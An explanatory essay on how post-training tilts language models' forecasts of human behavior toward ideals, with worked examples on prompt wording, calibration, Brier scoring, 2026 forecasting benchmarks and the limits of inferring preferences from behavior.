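A question about a quantity can be ambiguous because one adjective is missing. "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" could be about the average or about a sensible amount. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) compared a model's answers to such questions with its answers when the question specified "average" or "ideal". They published the final version in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*.

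The idea comes from research on people. In an experiment with 1,200 participants, Bear and colleagues invented an activity called "flubbing" and showed each person 100 amounts of it, each with a health grade. They then asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. These numbers differed from the participants' own estimates of the average when the best grades went to high or low amounts, but not when they went to a middling amount.

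The first version of the language-model study covered 36 everyday quantities, and GPT-4's unqualified answer fell on the ideal side of its average for 24 of them. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 leans toward the ideal, because a program that answered "3" to every question would have scored 26. Many of GPT-4's answers were near 3. Its ideals were mostly lower than its averages, and 19 of the ideals were zero, so a small number often landed on the ideal side by accident. The study also found no correlation between GPT-4's leanings on these quantities and people's, but that comparison uses the same suspect numbers.

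The later version covers 500 quantities. GPT-4's answer fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 (68%) of the 444 that remained after excluding those where the prompts failed or the average and the ideal were the same. Most of the other models also leaned toward the ideal. In each of five pairs of Llama models, the post-trained version leaned more than its base model, though four of the base models also leaned significantly. Because each model supplied its own averages and ideals, the results show that the wording changes the answer, but not how close any answer is to the truth.

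A better test uses "glubbing", an invented hobby that GPT-4 could not have learned about in training. The researchers gave it 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45, and a grade for each. They then asked it to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours", and repeated this 100 times for each way of grading.

| Hours with the best grades | Average of the numbers GPT-4 picked | GPT-4's answer when asked for the average |
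|---|---|---|
| High | 46.7 | 44.9 |
| Low | 36.5 | 45.0 |
| Near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could evidently work out the average, since it reported it correctly when asked. Its picks moved toward the better grades only when the wording allowed it, and they moved much further down than up. The picks still leaned toward the ideal when the prompt warned against picking a higher number or a lower one. The word "sample" may be part of the reason, since shops usually send out good samples.

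GPT-4 was asked to play a doctor and give a recovery time in weeks for each of 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its answer was shifted from its own average toward the ideal, which was usually a faster recovery. A hospital that used these numbers to plan its beds could have too few. But the researchers describe the task as deciding when to discharge a patient, which is a different question from how long patients take to recover. Mixing the two questions may partly explain the shift toward the ideal.

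GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The remedy is easy, though. Someone who wants an average should write "average", and someone who wants a forecast for one person should ask for a range and how likely the outcome is to fall within it.

### Which words make the difference

More recent models also respond to small changes in wording. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models cases about two people with identical qualifications but different demographic backgrounds. They asked what each person was likely to get and what each should get, then scored how well each model separated the two questions. The score is the share of cases in which the model recommended equal outcomes minus the share in which it predicted them, so a model scores high if it expects discrimination but doesn't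 recommend it.

Researchers removed single words from a simplified prompt on 120 of the cases. The advice version began "You are the sole decision maker" and asked what each person should get. Deleting "should" changed the average score by less than 0.03 for every model, because the opening phrase was enough to signal a decision. This suggests that a prompt asking for a forecast of what a minister will do should not begin with "You are the minister".

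The forecast version asked what each person was "most likely" to get "in the real world". Deleting "likely" lowered scores much more. GPT-OSS 120B's score fell from 0.51 to 0.06, and the scores of two Claude models and Qwen3-32B fell by 0.16 to 0.28. With only "in the real world" to mark the question as a forecast, the models' predictions shifted toward equal treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 also dropped from first place to third. A buyer who compares models using one loosely worded forecast question may therefore choose the wrong model.

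Other verbs can change the question. According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), "should" conveys a recommendation and "have to" conveys a constraint. "What does the minister have to do?" may therefore get an answer about her legal duties. The paper also cites evidence that such words in a user's prompt can bias a model's moral judgments.

How a prompt presents the options also matters. When a prompt required a choice between two equally qualified people, all six models favored whichever came first. An adviser can guard against this by asking again with the options in a different order and by letting the model answer that two of them are about equally good. When Bhargava and colleagues added names to the candidates, the rate of equal treatment fell by about six percentage points, and naming a state in a military question may also affect the advice.

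### Rewriting a muddled prompt

Suppose a transport ministry types this into its decision-support system: "You are the transport minister. The rail union is threatening to strike on Monday. What would a sensible minister do next?" The prompt combines all three common wordings, and "sensible" adds an undefined standard. The ministry would do better to ask up to four questions.

1. **Forecast of the other actor.** "The rail union's members vote on Thursday on whether to strike on Monday. The ministry will make no new offer before the vote. What is the probability that they vote to strike?"
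2. **Conditional forecasts.** "Suppose they vote to strike. What is the probability that the union calls off the strike before Monday if the ministry (a) raises its pay offer from 3% to 5%, (b) proposes binding arbitration or (c) makes no new offer? Answer separately for each. Change only the ministry's action, and do not infer from it that the ministry knows something this description leaves out."
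3. **Recommendation.** "Advise the transport minister, who wants the lowest total cost from the pay deal and any strike. Using the probabilities and costs below, recommend (a), (b), (c) or a better option. Show the expected cost of each and say which figures would change your recommendation. Do not count it in an option's favor that ministers often choose it."
4. **Forecast of the client, if someone needs it.** "Suppose the members vote to strike. By Sunday night, will the minister choose (a), (b), (c) or something else? Give a probability for each."

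The first question doesn't need separate figures for each option because the members vote before the ministry acts. The last sentence of the second question serves the same purpose as the "do" in the expected-value formula. Without it, a model could overestimate what a higher offer would achieve, because ministries may tend to raise their offers when they have heard privately that the union is ready to settle.

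For the third question, suppose a strike would cost 50 million, the higher pay offer would cost 30 million if the union accepts it, and arbitration would cost 15 million. If the strike goes ahead, the ministry withdraws its offer and pays only for the strike.

| Option | Chance that the union calls off the strike | Expected cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the pay offer | 0.8 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 |
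| Propose arbitration | 0.6 | 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 50 = 29 |
| Make no new offer | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 |

The advice is to propose arbitration. The minister can also see that raising the offer would be cheaper if the chance that arbitration stops the strike were below about 0.46. The original prompt might have produced the answer "A sensible minister would raise the offer", perhaps because most ministers do. She would have had no way to tell that raising the offer was likely to cost her 5 million more.

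The fourth question is for other people, such as a freight company deciding whether to book trucks for Monday. The minister doesn't need it to make her choice, though she may want to ask how the union has prepared for the choice it expects her to make.

It makes sense to ask the forecasting questions in separate conversations that don't mention the minister's aims. If the prompt includes those aims, the model might adjust its probabilities to suit them, as human analysts sometimes do. The ministry can then paste the probabilities into the third question.

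Careful wording tells the model which question to answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Asking a post-trained model to predict a human doesn't remove its normative bias. Shapira and colleagues found that base models kept their advantage over post-trained models in repeated games across different prompt wordings.

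## Getting an accurate forecast of behavior from a model trained to assist

How much normative bias distorts a forecast depends on how the developer trained the model and on what kind of behavior it has to predict.

### How post-training tilts a probability

In a common kind of preference training, the developer rewards the model for replies that judges like and penalizes it for moving far from the base model. Shapira and colleagues give the formula for the model that best balances the reward against the penalty:

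π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here x is a possible output, such as the word "retaliate" or "cooperate" in a prediction of a rival's next move. The base model gives x the probability π0(x), and the trained model gives it π*(x). The reward r(x) measures how much the judges approve of x. β sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the probabilities more. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so each product must be divided by the sum of all the products to make the probabilities add up to one.

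Suppose the base model correctly gives a rival a 0.6 chance of retaliating and a 0.4 chance of cooperating. The judges' reward for cooperation is 1 higher than for retaliation, and β is 0.5. Cooperation then gets a weight of 0.4 × exp(1/0.5) = 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96, while retaliation keeps its weight of 0.6. The trained model's probability of cooperation is 2.96/(2.96 + 0.6), or about 0.83, more than twice the true rate. It would be 0.64 with β at 1 and 0.97 with β at 0.25.

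The same tilt can also improve a forecast. If people in some situation cooperate 95% of the time and the base model predicts only 70%, the training raises the prediction to about 95%.

The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. It also doesn't show whether rewarding agreeable replies affects a model's predictions at all, since a judge who dislikes retaliation might still approve of an accurate warning that a rival will retaliate. The only way to find out is to compare the model's predictions with real behavior.

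### Repeated games and one-time choices

Shapira and colleagues made such a comparison with 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale. The other games were a price negotiation and two classic matrix games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

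For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer as the next word. They correlated these probabilities with what people did. In each comparison, the model with the higher correlation won.

| Decisions to predict | Wins for the base model | Wins for the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
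| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Misreading the task as a request to play well doesn't seem to explain the post-trained models' losses. Base models still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do. Telling the models to be selfish also changed little (100 to 6).

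First-round results in the repeated games were more like those in the one-shot games. Post-trained models predicted behavior better than base models by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models predicted better, by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. By then the players had a history, and people with a history bluff, hold grudges and retaliate against bad offers. Post-training seems to make models worse at predicting that kind of behavior.

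Normative bias is a plausible explanation, but the correlations don't measure it directly. A forecaster whose probabilities of cooperation were all 0.2 too high would have the same correlation as one without that error. The results show that post-trained models are worse at predicting which offers people will accept, a more serious fault than being too optimistic overall.

"Normative" also covers two ideals here, agreeable behavior and the play that game theory prescribes. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were usually closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices also tended to follow it, with a correlation of 0.62. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which judges are unlikely to find agreeable, so a preference for nice behavior can't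 explain the whole pattern. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such games are common in training texts and that post-training may reinforce the textbook answer.

### Evidence from psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a much broader collection of behavior called Psych-201. It holds nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in tasks such as choosing between gambles, learning which of two options pays better or deciding whether "seaplane" is an English word. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to each response the person actually made.

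Base models did better in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was d = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, so these gaps are slight.

The gap between base and instruction-trained models in predicting people may be growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the newest instruction-trained models do not necessarily predict people worse than the old ones did.

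Binz and colleagues found that the answer post-trained models ranked first matched the person's response less often, so the models' lower scores don't come only from overconfidence. Post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, which could lower their scores even if they ranked the right answer first.

Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers made almost no difference to a model's predictions of that person's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Many users include such descriptions to try to make a model more human, but in this case the transcripts already showed what the person had done earlier in the session, which may have made the description redundant. Someone forecasting a minister's decision should probably prioritize her past decisions over her age and background when writing the prompt.

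Further training can also make a model better at prediction. Researchers trained Centaur, a version of Llama, on the choices people made in an earlier, smaller collection of experiments. On tasks outside its training data, its predictions improved by d = 0.28, about twice the usual loss from post-training. The loss therefore seems to come from what developers reward, and a developer might avoid it by labeling each case with both what people did and what they should have done.

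### Where people agree and where they differ

A forecaster often needs to predict how a group will behave, such as what share of residents will comply with a new rule. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested models on this kind of prediction in *SIMBENCH*, using 20 sets of surveys and experiments. Each model estimated how a group's answers to a question would divide. A perfect estimate scored 100, and an estimate no better than giving every answer the same probability scored 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.

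The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-trained versions on questions sorted by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (the answers divide evenly). Where people largely agreed, instruction training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two answers. On more divided questions, the base models did better.

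Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction training directly added about 6.5 points, probably because the models followed the task better, but took away about 1.7 by making their answers less varied. Forecasts can still be poor when people agree. Even the leading models often did worse than predicting an even split of answers on questionnaires about manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies, where an assistant learns to avoid many of the answers people honestly give.

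### Why the studies disagree about simple tasks

Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people's lottery choices better than base models did, while Binz and colleagues found that base models did better on average in every domain, including risky choices. The studies measured success differently, which explains part of the conflict. Suppose 50%, 60% and 70% of people accept three gambles, and a model predicts 79%, 89% and 99%. The predictions correlate perfectly with the actual rates because their order and spacing are right, even though each is 29 percentage points too high.

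A likelihood score, the kind used for Psych-201, is much harsher on overconfidence. It penalizes each response by minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that response. On the third gamble, the overconfident model's average penalty is 1.39, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives 0.70. An overconfident model can therefore beat another model on correlation but have a worse likelihood score.

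The data also differ. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery on its own and compared the forecast with the choices of about 30 people. In Psych-201, a lottery may come late in a session, when the model's input already includes dozens of the same person's choices. Predicting that person's next choice may be more like predicting the fifth round of a bargaining game than predicting a choice in an isolated lottery.

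In SimBench, Hu and colleagues took base models' forecasts from next-word probabilities but asked instruction-trained models to write down percentages, because each kind of model did better that way. The comparison helps a buyer who wants the best result from each model, but it can't isolate the effect of training because the method differed too. The choice of models also matters, since the gap between base and instruction-trained models in the Qwen family was tiny until Qwen3.

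A post-trained model is probably adequate for forecasting a one-time choice that most people would make the same way. A base model, or one trained on behavior, is most worth trying for a long dispute between parties with a history.

### Forecasts that make people too rational

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) found that models can use an ideal as a forecast. They asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave less rational answers, which were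 closer to what people chose.

Reasoning had mixed effects. Without it, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with people's choices. It seems that reasoning helped the model identify the better gamble, and that the model then made predictions as if people would identify it too. For Llama-3-70B, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.53 to 0.62 but raised the average squared error from 0.11 to 0.16, partly because each reasoned prediction was all or nothing. In SimBench, extra reasoning made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by about one point.

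Liu and colleagues tested no base models, so they couldn't tell whether post-training caused the problem. They point out that editing removes mistakes from books and articles, so the original training text may already make people look too sensible.

Human reviewers may not notice when a model overestimates how rationally people act. When GPT-4o and people inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, their inferences had a correlation of 0.97, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. An analyst may therefore find a forecast convincing because they make the same mistake as the model.

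### Describing a group instead of imitating its members

To get a forecast for a group, a user can either have the model play one member at a time and count the answers, or ask it once how the answers will divide. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that the first method fails badly. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time.

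The researchers then tried both methods on 100 opinion questions for which they had real survey results. In the first, GPT-4o played 100 people with different backgrounds and answered each question once as each of them. The resulting distribution was off by 0.46 on average, meaning that 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the survey. The second method, asking the model once for the percentages, was off by 0.22 on average. Copying the backgrounds of actual respondents didn't help the first method, because the model often had one fixed answer per character. When the researchers repeated some of the cases 50 times each, the character gave the same answer every time in 57% of them.

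This failure grows with post-training. Jang and colleagues asked a small open model, OLMo-2, to reproduce target distributions at successive stages of its training. Its average error was 0.24 as a base model, 0.32 after training on sample conversations, 0.41 after preference training, and 0.44 after training on problems with checkable answers. The error was already rising before preference training, which rewards the model for pleasing judges, so the tilt formula can't fully explain the increase.

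In the repeated games, Shapira and colleagues read next-word probabilities, which post-training distorts most, and didn't ask the models for a written percentage. Their post-trained models may have been able to predict people better than those probabilities showed. But a written percentage can still be biased. Liu and colleagues also asked for the proportion of people who would choose each gamble, and the answers were only slightly less rational.

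A model's own choices are an even poorer substitute for a forecast. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested a routine purchase. But only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed the change in sensitivity to price and quality that research on people predicts. A shop that used these models to simulate customers might correctly predict that a "treat yourself" display would increase premium sales but still set the wrong price.

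### Choosing the model and asking for a distribution

A user who wants an accurate forecast should start by testing several models on past decisions of the kind she needs to predict. The candidates should include a current post-trained model and, for behavior that depends on a long history, an open base model and a model trained on human choices. The test should match the exact task, because *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that leading general models did best at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavior did well at matching the spread of answers in a group.

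Base models are harder to use because companies often keep the base versions of their best models private, and the ones they release need a carefully structured prompt. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured ending from their prompt, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

The user should then ask for the whole distribution in one request and include the history of the dispute in the prompt. The model can give the distribution as counts out of 100 similar cases or, for one named actor, as a probability for each action. With a base model, the user can read the probabilities of the possible answers directly.

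Some simulations need a separate answer for each person. Jang and colleagues reduced the error in that case from 0.46 to 0.36 by varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls. The error was still much higher than when they asked the model for the percentages.

### Calibrating on real behavior

Calibration corrects a model's probabilities using what people did in past cases. Suppose the model gave cooperation a probability of about 0.83 in 100 past disputes, and the rival cooperated in 40 of them. The next time the model gives 0.83 in a similar dispute, the calibrated forecast is 0.40.

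With fewer cases, she can fit a formula known as Platt scaling:

log-odds of the corrected forecast = a + b × log-odds of the original forecast

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b are the numbers that best fit the past cases. In the retaliation example, a = −2 and b = 1 would undo the tilt exactly. The log-odds of 0.83 is about 1.6, and subtracting 2 gives −0.4, which is the log-odds of 0.40.

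A single correction works only if the bias is about the same in every case. The reversal after round one suggests that it isn't, so first encounters and long disputes may need separate corrections. Calibration also can't restore information that the model has lost. As long as b is positive, calibration leaves the forecasts in the same order, so if the original forecasts don't distinguish the rivals who will retaliate from the rest, the corrected ones won't either.

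The user should fit the correction on one set of cases and test it on another. The test cases should be more recent than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may reproduce outcomes from that data instead of forecasting them. If she compares the model with human forecasters, she should correct both sets of forecasts in the same way. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one language model beat a human crowd only after researchers applied Platt scaling to its forecasts but not to the crowd's.

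### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a rival retaliates in six of ten disputes. A forecaster who gives retaliation a probability of 0.6 every time scores

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

The tilted model, which gives retaliation only 0.17, scores

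(6 × 0.83² + 4 × 0.17²) / 10 = 0.42

Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, so the tilted model does much worse than a person who knows nothing about the rival.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains as one that gives forecasters an incentive to report what they truly believe. In the example, moving from 0.6 to either 0.5 or 0.7 worsens the score to 0.25. Counting correct calls doesn't create this incentive. A forecaster who says 0.6 and one who says 1.0 both make the right call six times out of ten, but the second has a Brier score of 0.40.

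A score means little without something to compare it to. The forecaster who always says 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but scores barely better than 0.25, because she cannot tell one dispute from another. A useful model has to score better than the *base rate*, a constant forecast equal to how often the event usually happens.

### How well models forecast public events in late 2026

Without access to news, models from 2025 beat the base rate by a small margin. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave them questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On events after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate (lower is better). Their scores on political questions ranged from 0.165 to 0.219, but there were at most 64 of those questions. Some of the events happened before the training cutoffs of the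 two newest models, but those models did no better than the others.

Systems that search for news and combine several forecasts are far ahead of this. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. As recently as October 2025, the best model had scored 0.102 and trailed them by 0.017, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. (These scores aren't comparable with those from Polymarket, because the questions differ.)

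Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells human forecasts, but its objection about models copying market prices deserves an answer. Some ForecastBench questions include the current prediction-market price, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market prices by August. The institute that runs ForecastBench cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

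Live competitions avoid the problem of an old human baseline, and their results support the same conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that in another Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

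Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers them close.

This success is compatible with normative bias. The winning systems gather current evidence and state probabilities directly, and on many questions about public events, no answer would please a judge more than another. A system can also have a good average score and still make errors on questions where people behave badly. A user who cares about retaliation or broken promises should score those cases separately.

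Advice depends mostly on conditional forecasts, and the evidence that models make these well is weaker. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what would have happened.

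## Choosing training data and objectives that keep the two apart

The meaning of a model's answer depends on the objective its developer trained it on. If a farmer asks four models trained on different objectives when to plant, and all four answer "plant early", the same answer means four different things.

| Training objective | What "plant early" means |
|---|---|
| Imitate all records | Farmers in this position usually planted early. |
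| Imitate successful records | Farmers in this position who did well usually planted early. |
| Win approval | Someone rating the answers would probably like this one. |
| Earn reward for results | Planting early scored well on the developer's measure of success. |

The first answer is a forecast of behavior. The fourth comes closest to a recommendation, as long as the measure fits the farmer's aims. If the developer measured the size of the harvest, the recommended date may yield more grain but less money. Developers often combine several objectives in one model, which makes it hard to tell which of these meanings an answer has.

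### Copying only the successes

Trying to turn a forecast into advice by removing the failures from the records can go wrong, as the invented figures below for 200 farms show.

| Planting date | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average profit | Farms earning over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (100 farms) | 30 earn $90,000 | 70 lose $40,000 to frost | −$1,000 | 30 |
| Late (100 farms) | 80 earn $30,000 | 20 earn $10,000 | $26,000 | 0 |

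Planting late earns $27,000 more on average, but every farm that earned over $50,000 planted early. A model trained only on those farms will always output "plant early", because its training data leaves out the 70 farms that planted early and lost money.

A lower bar helps in this case. If the developer keeps every farm that made a profit, 30 early planters and 100 late planters remain, and the model says "plant early" only 23% of the time. But suppose early planting had been the custom, with 900 farms planting early and 100 late. The profitable farms would then include 270 early planters and 100 late ones, and the model would say "plant early" 73% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows why:

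P(a | success) ∝ P(a) · P(success | a)

The first factor on the right is how often people take the action, so the answer still includes the forecast of behavior. The second is the chance of clearing the bar, which doesn't reflect how much the other farms lost.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) identifies this fault in a family of machine-learning methods that includes Decision Transformer. These methods train a model to predict which action preceded a given result, then ask it for the action that precedes a good one. In the paper's simplest example, a player chooses between two gambles and a safe option that always pays 1, and the training data contains each choice equally often. One gamble pays 1 half the time but has an average payoff of −2.5. It accounts for a third of the rounds that paid exactly 1, so a model asked for a payoff of 1 takes that gamble a third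 of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the proportion stays the same.

Paster and colleagues proved that such a model reliably reaches a target only if the past attempts that reached it were no luckier than the rest. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts past attempts into groups so that an attempt's group gives no clue to its luck. It then replaces each attempt's result with its group's average and trains the model to aim for a high average. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling game, while Decision Transformer scored −0.02. ESPER also led by 0.99 to 0.80 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and by 0.81 to 0.57 in the number puzzle 2048. A method that estimates the value of each action directly also solved the gambling game but did worse than ESPER in the other two games.

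Copying successes works much better where luck plays little part, as in mathematics, where a correct proof stays correct. Most of the standard tests for these methods also involved almost no chance, which Paster and colleagues say had hidden the problem. Averaging the results for each action removes the effect of luck but not of confounders, such as the sheltered fields on farms that plant early.

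### Why behavior does not reveal what people want

A developer could instead try to infer a client's aims from her past choices and recommend whatever serves those aims. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) explains that this is harder than it looks because aims are mental states that the data doesn't record. The developer has to work backward from behavior, much as a submarine's crew works out distances from the timing of echoes. The crew can do so because physicists know how sound travels through water, and a developer needs a comparable account of how aims lead to actions.

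Kleinberg et al. imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces them with large ones, and she eats far more than she wants to. The pantry forecasts her eating very well, and more data would improve its forecasts without revealing which bags she regrets.

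Records of expert decisions have the same weakness. A developer who trains a model on radiologists' diagnoses wants to capture their expertise, but the records also include diagnoses they made when tired. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, and they knew of no system for automating medical judgments that allowed for fatigue. The error is easier to see in baseball. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call an irregular oval, and a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval. A league could train the robot on the rule book instead, but there is no equivalent for reading X-rays.

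The best real-world evidence Kleinberg et al. give comes from an audit of Facebook. Users in the United States said they valued posts from Black and White friends about equally, yet the feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends didn't show this pattern. Kleinberg et al. think this is because people scroll through a feed almost automatically but choose friends deliberately. A laboratory experiment supports this explanation, since time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

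They suggest two partial remedies. A developer can compare quick behavior, such as clicking on an article, with slower behavior, such as reading it to the end. Where the two differ a lot, clicks are poor evidence of what people want. The developer can also survey a small sample of users and apply the results to similar people. If 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and teenage athletes don't, the pantry can treat the two groups differently. Both remedies assume that considered choices and statements reflect what people want better than hasty ones do. That seems reasonable, but data on behavior can't confirm it.

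### The theorem that behavior alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, π. A pair (p, R) is a possible explanation if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with that planner and those values would behave this way.

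The theorem is that for any behavior π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Since p(R) = π for every R, the behavior doesn't rule out any reward function.

At least four explanations fit the pantry owner's behavior:

- She wants to eat exactly as many Doritos as she does, and she acts rationally.
- She wants the opposite, and at every step she does what she likes least.
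- She wants nothing in particular, and her actions don't depend on her wants.
- She wants to eat fewer Doritos, and she has limited self-control.

If spelled out in full, all four explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so observing her for longer won't distinguish them. A forecaster can therefore use any of them. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about scientific theories that make identical predictions. But an adviser has to choose, because the first explanation supports ordering more Doritos and the fourth supports ordering fewer.

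Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter than a description of π. The first three consist of π plus a line or two of code, so they are about as short as possible. The fourth also has to specify how strong her biases are and when they operate. Simplicity can't even distinguish an explanation from one with both the values and the planner reversed, since the reversal adds only one line.

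Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is always longer, but this is a conjecture they haven't proved. They also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. The basic theorem depends on neither the conjecture nor the choice of language. If an assistant makes no assumptions about a person's errors, then whatever it does, some possible set of values would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

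### How much an adviser has to assume

Nobody advises people without making assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The two researchers hope that a few minimal assumptions, plus enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

Economists have shown how to separate what people choose from what they want. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that change with an arbitrary feature of how the options appear, such as which one a form preselects. Suppose an employer preselects a pension plan for half of its staff, and 90% of them end up in it. The other half have to sign up themselves, and 50% do. Assume that preselection never puts anyone off the plan, and that people who would make the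 same choice either way are choosing what they want. Then 50% would join either way, 10% would stay out either way, and 40% would join only if the plan were preselected. Among the 60% who choose consistently, five in six want the plan.

These assumptions don't determine what the other 40% want. To say anything about that, an analyst has to know how people's preferences relate to how strongly the form influences their choices. Goldin and Reck developed tools for studying that relationship and applied them to data on automatic pension enrollment.

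An adviser who understands a person's errors can learn from them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can reveal more about her aims than a perfectly rational one, as long as the observer has the right model of her errors. For example, someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one is better, while someone who slips more often when the options are close also reveals how close they are. But when Chan and colleagues treated systematic errors as random, the inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behavior.

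*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports mixed results from trying to also learn people's errors from data. Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate model of planning, and the losses from that approximation outweighed the gains from learning. The paper recommends combining data with known human biases.

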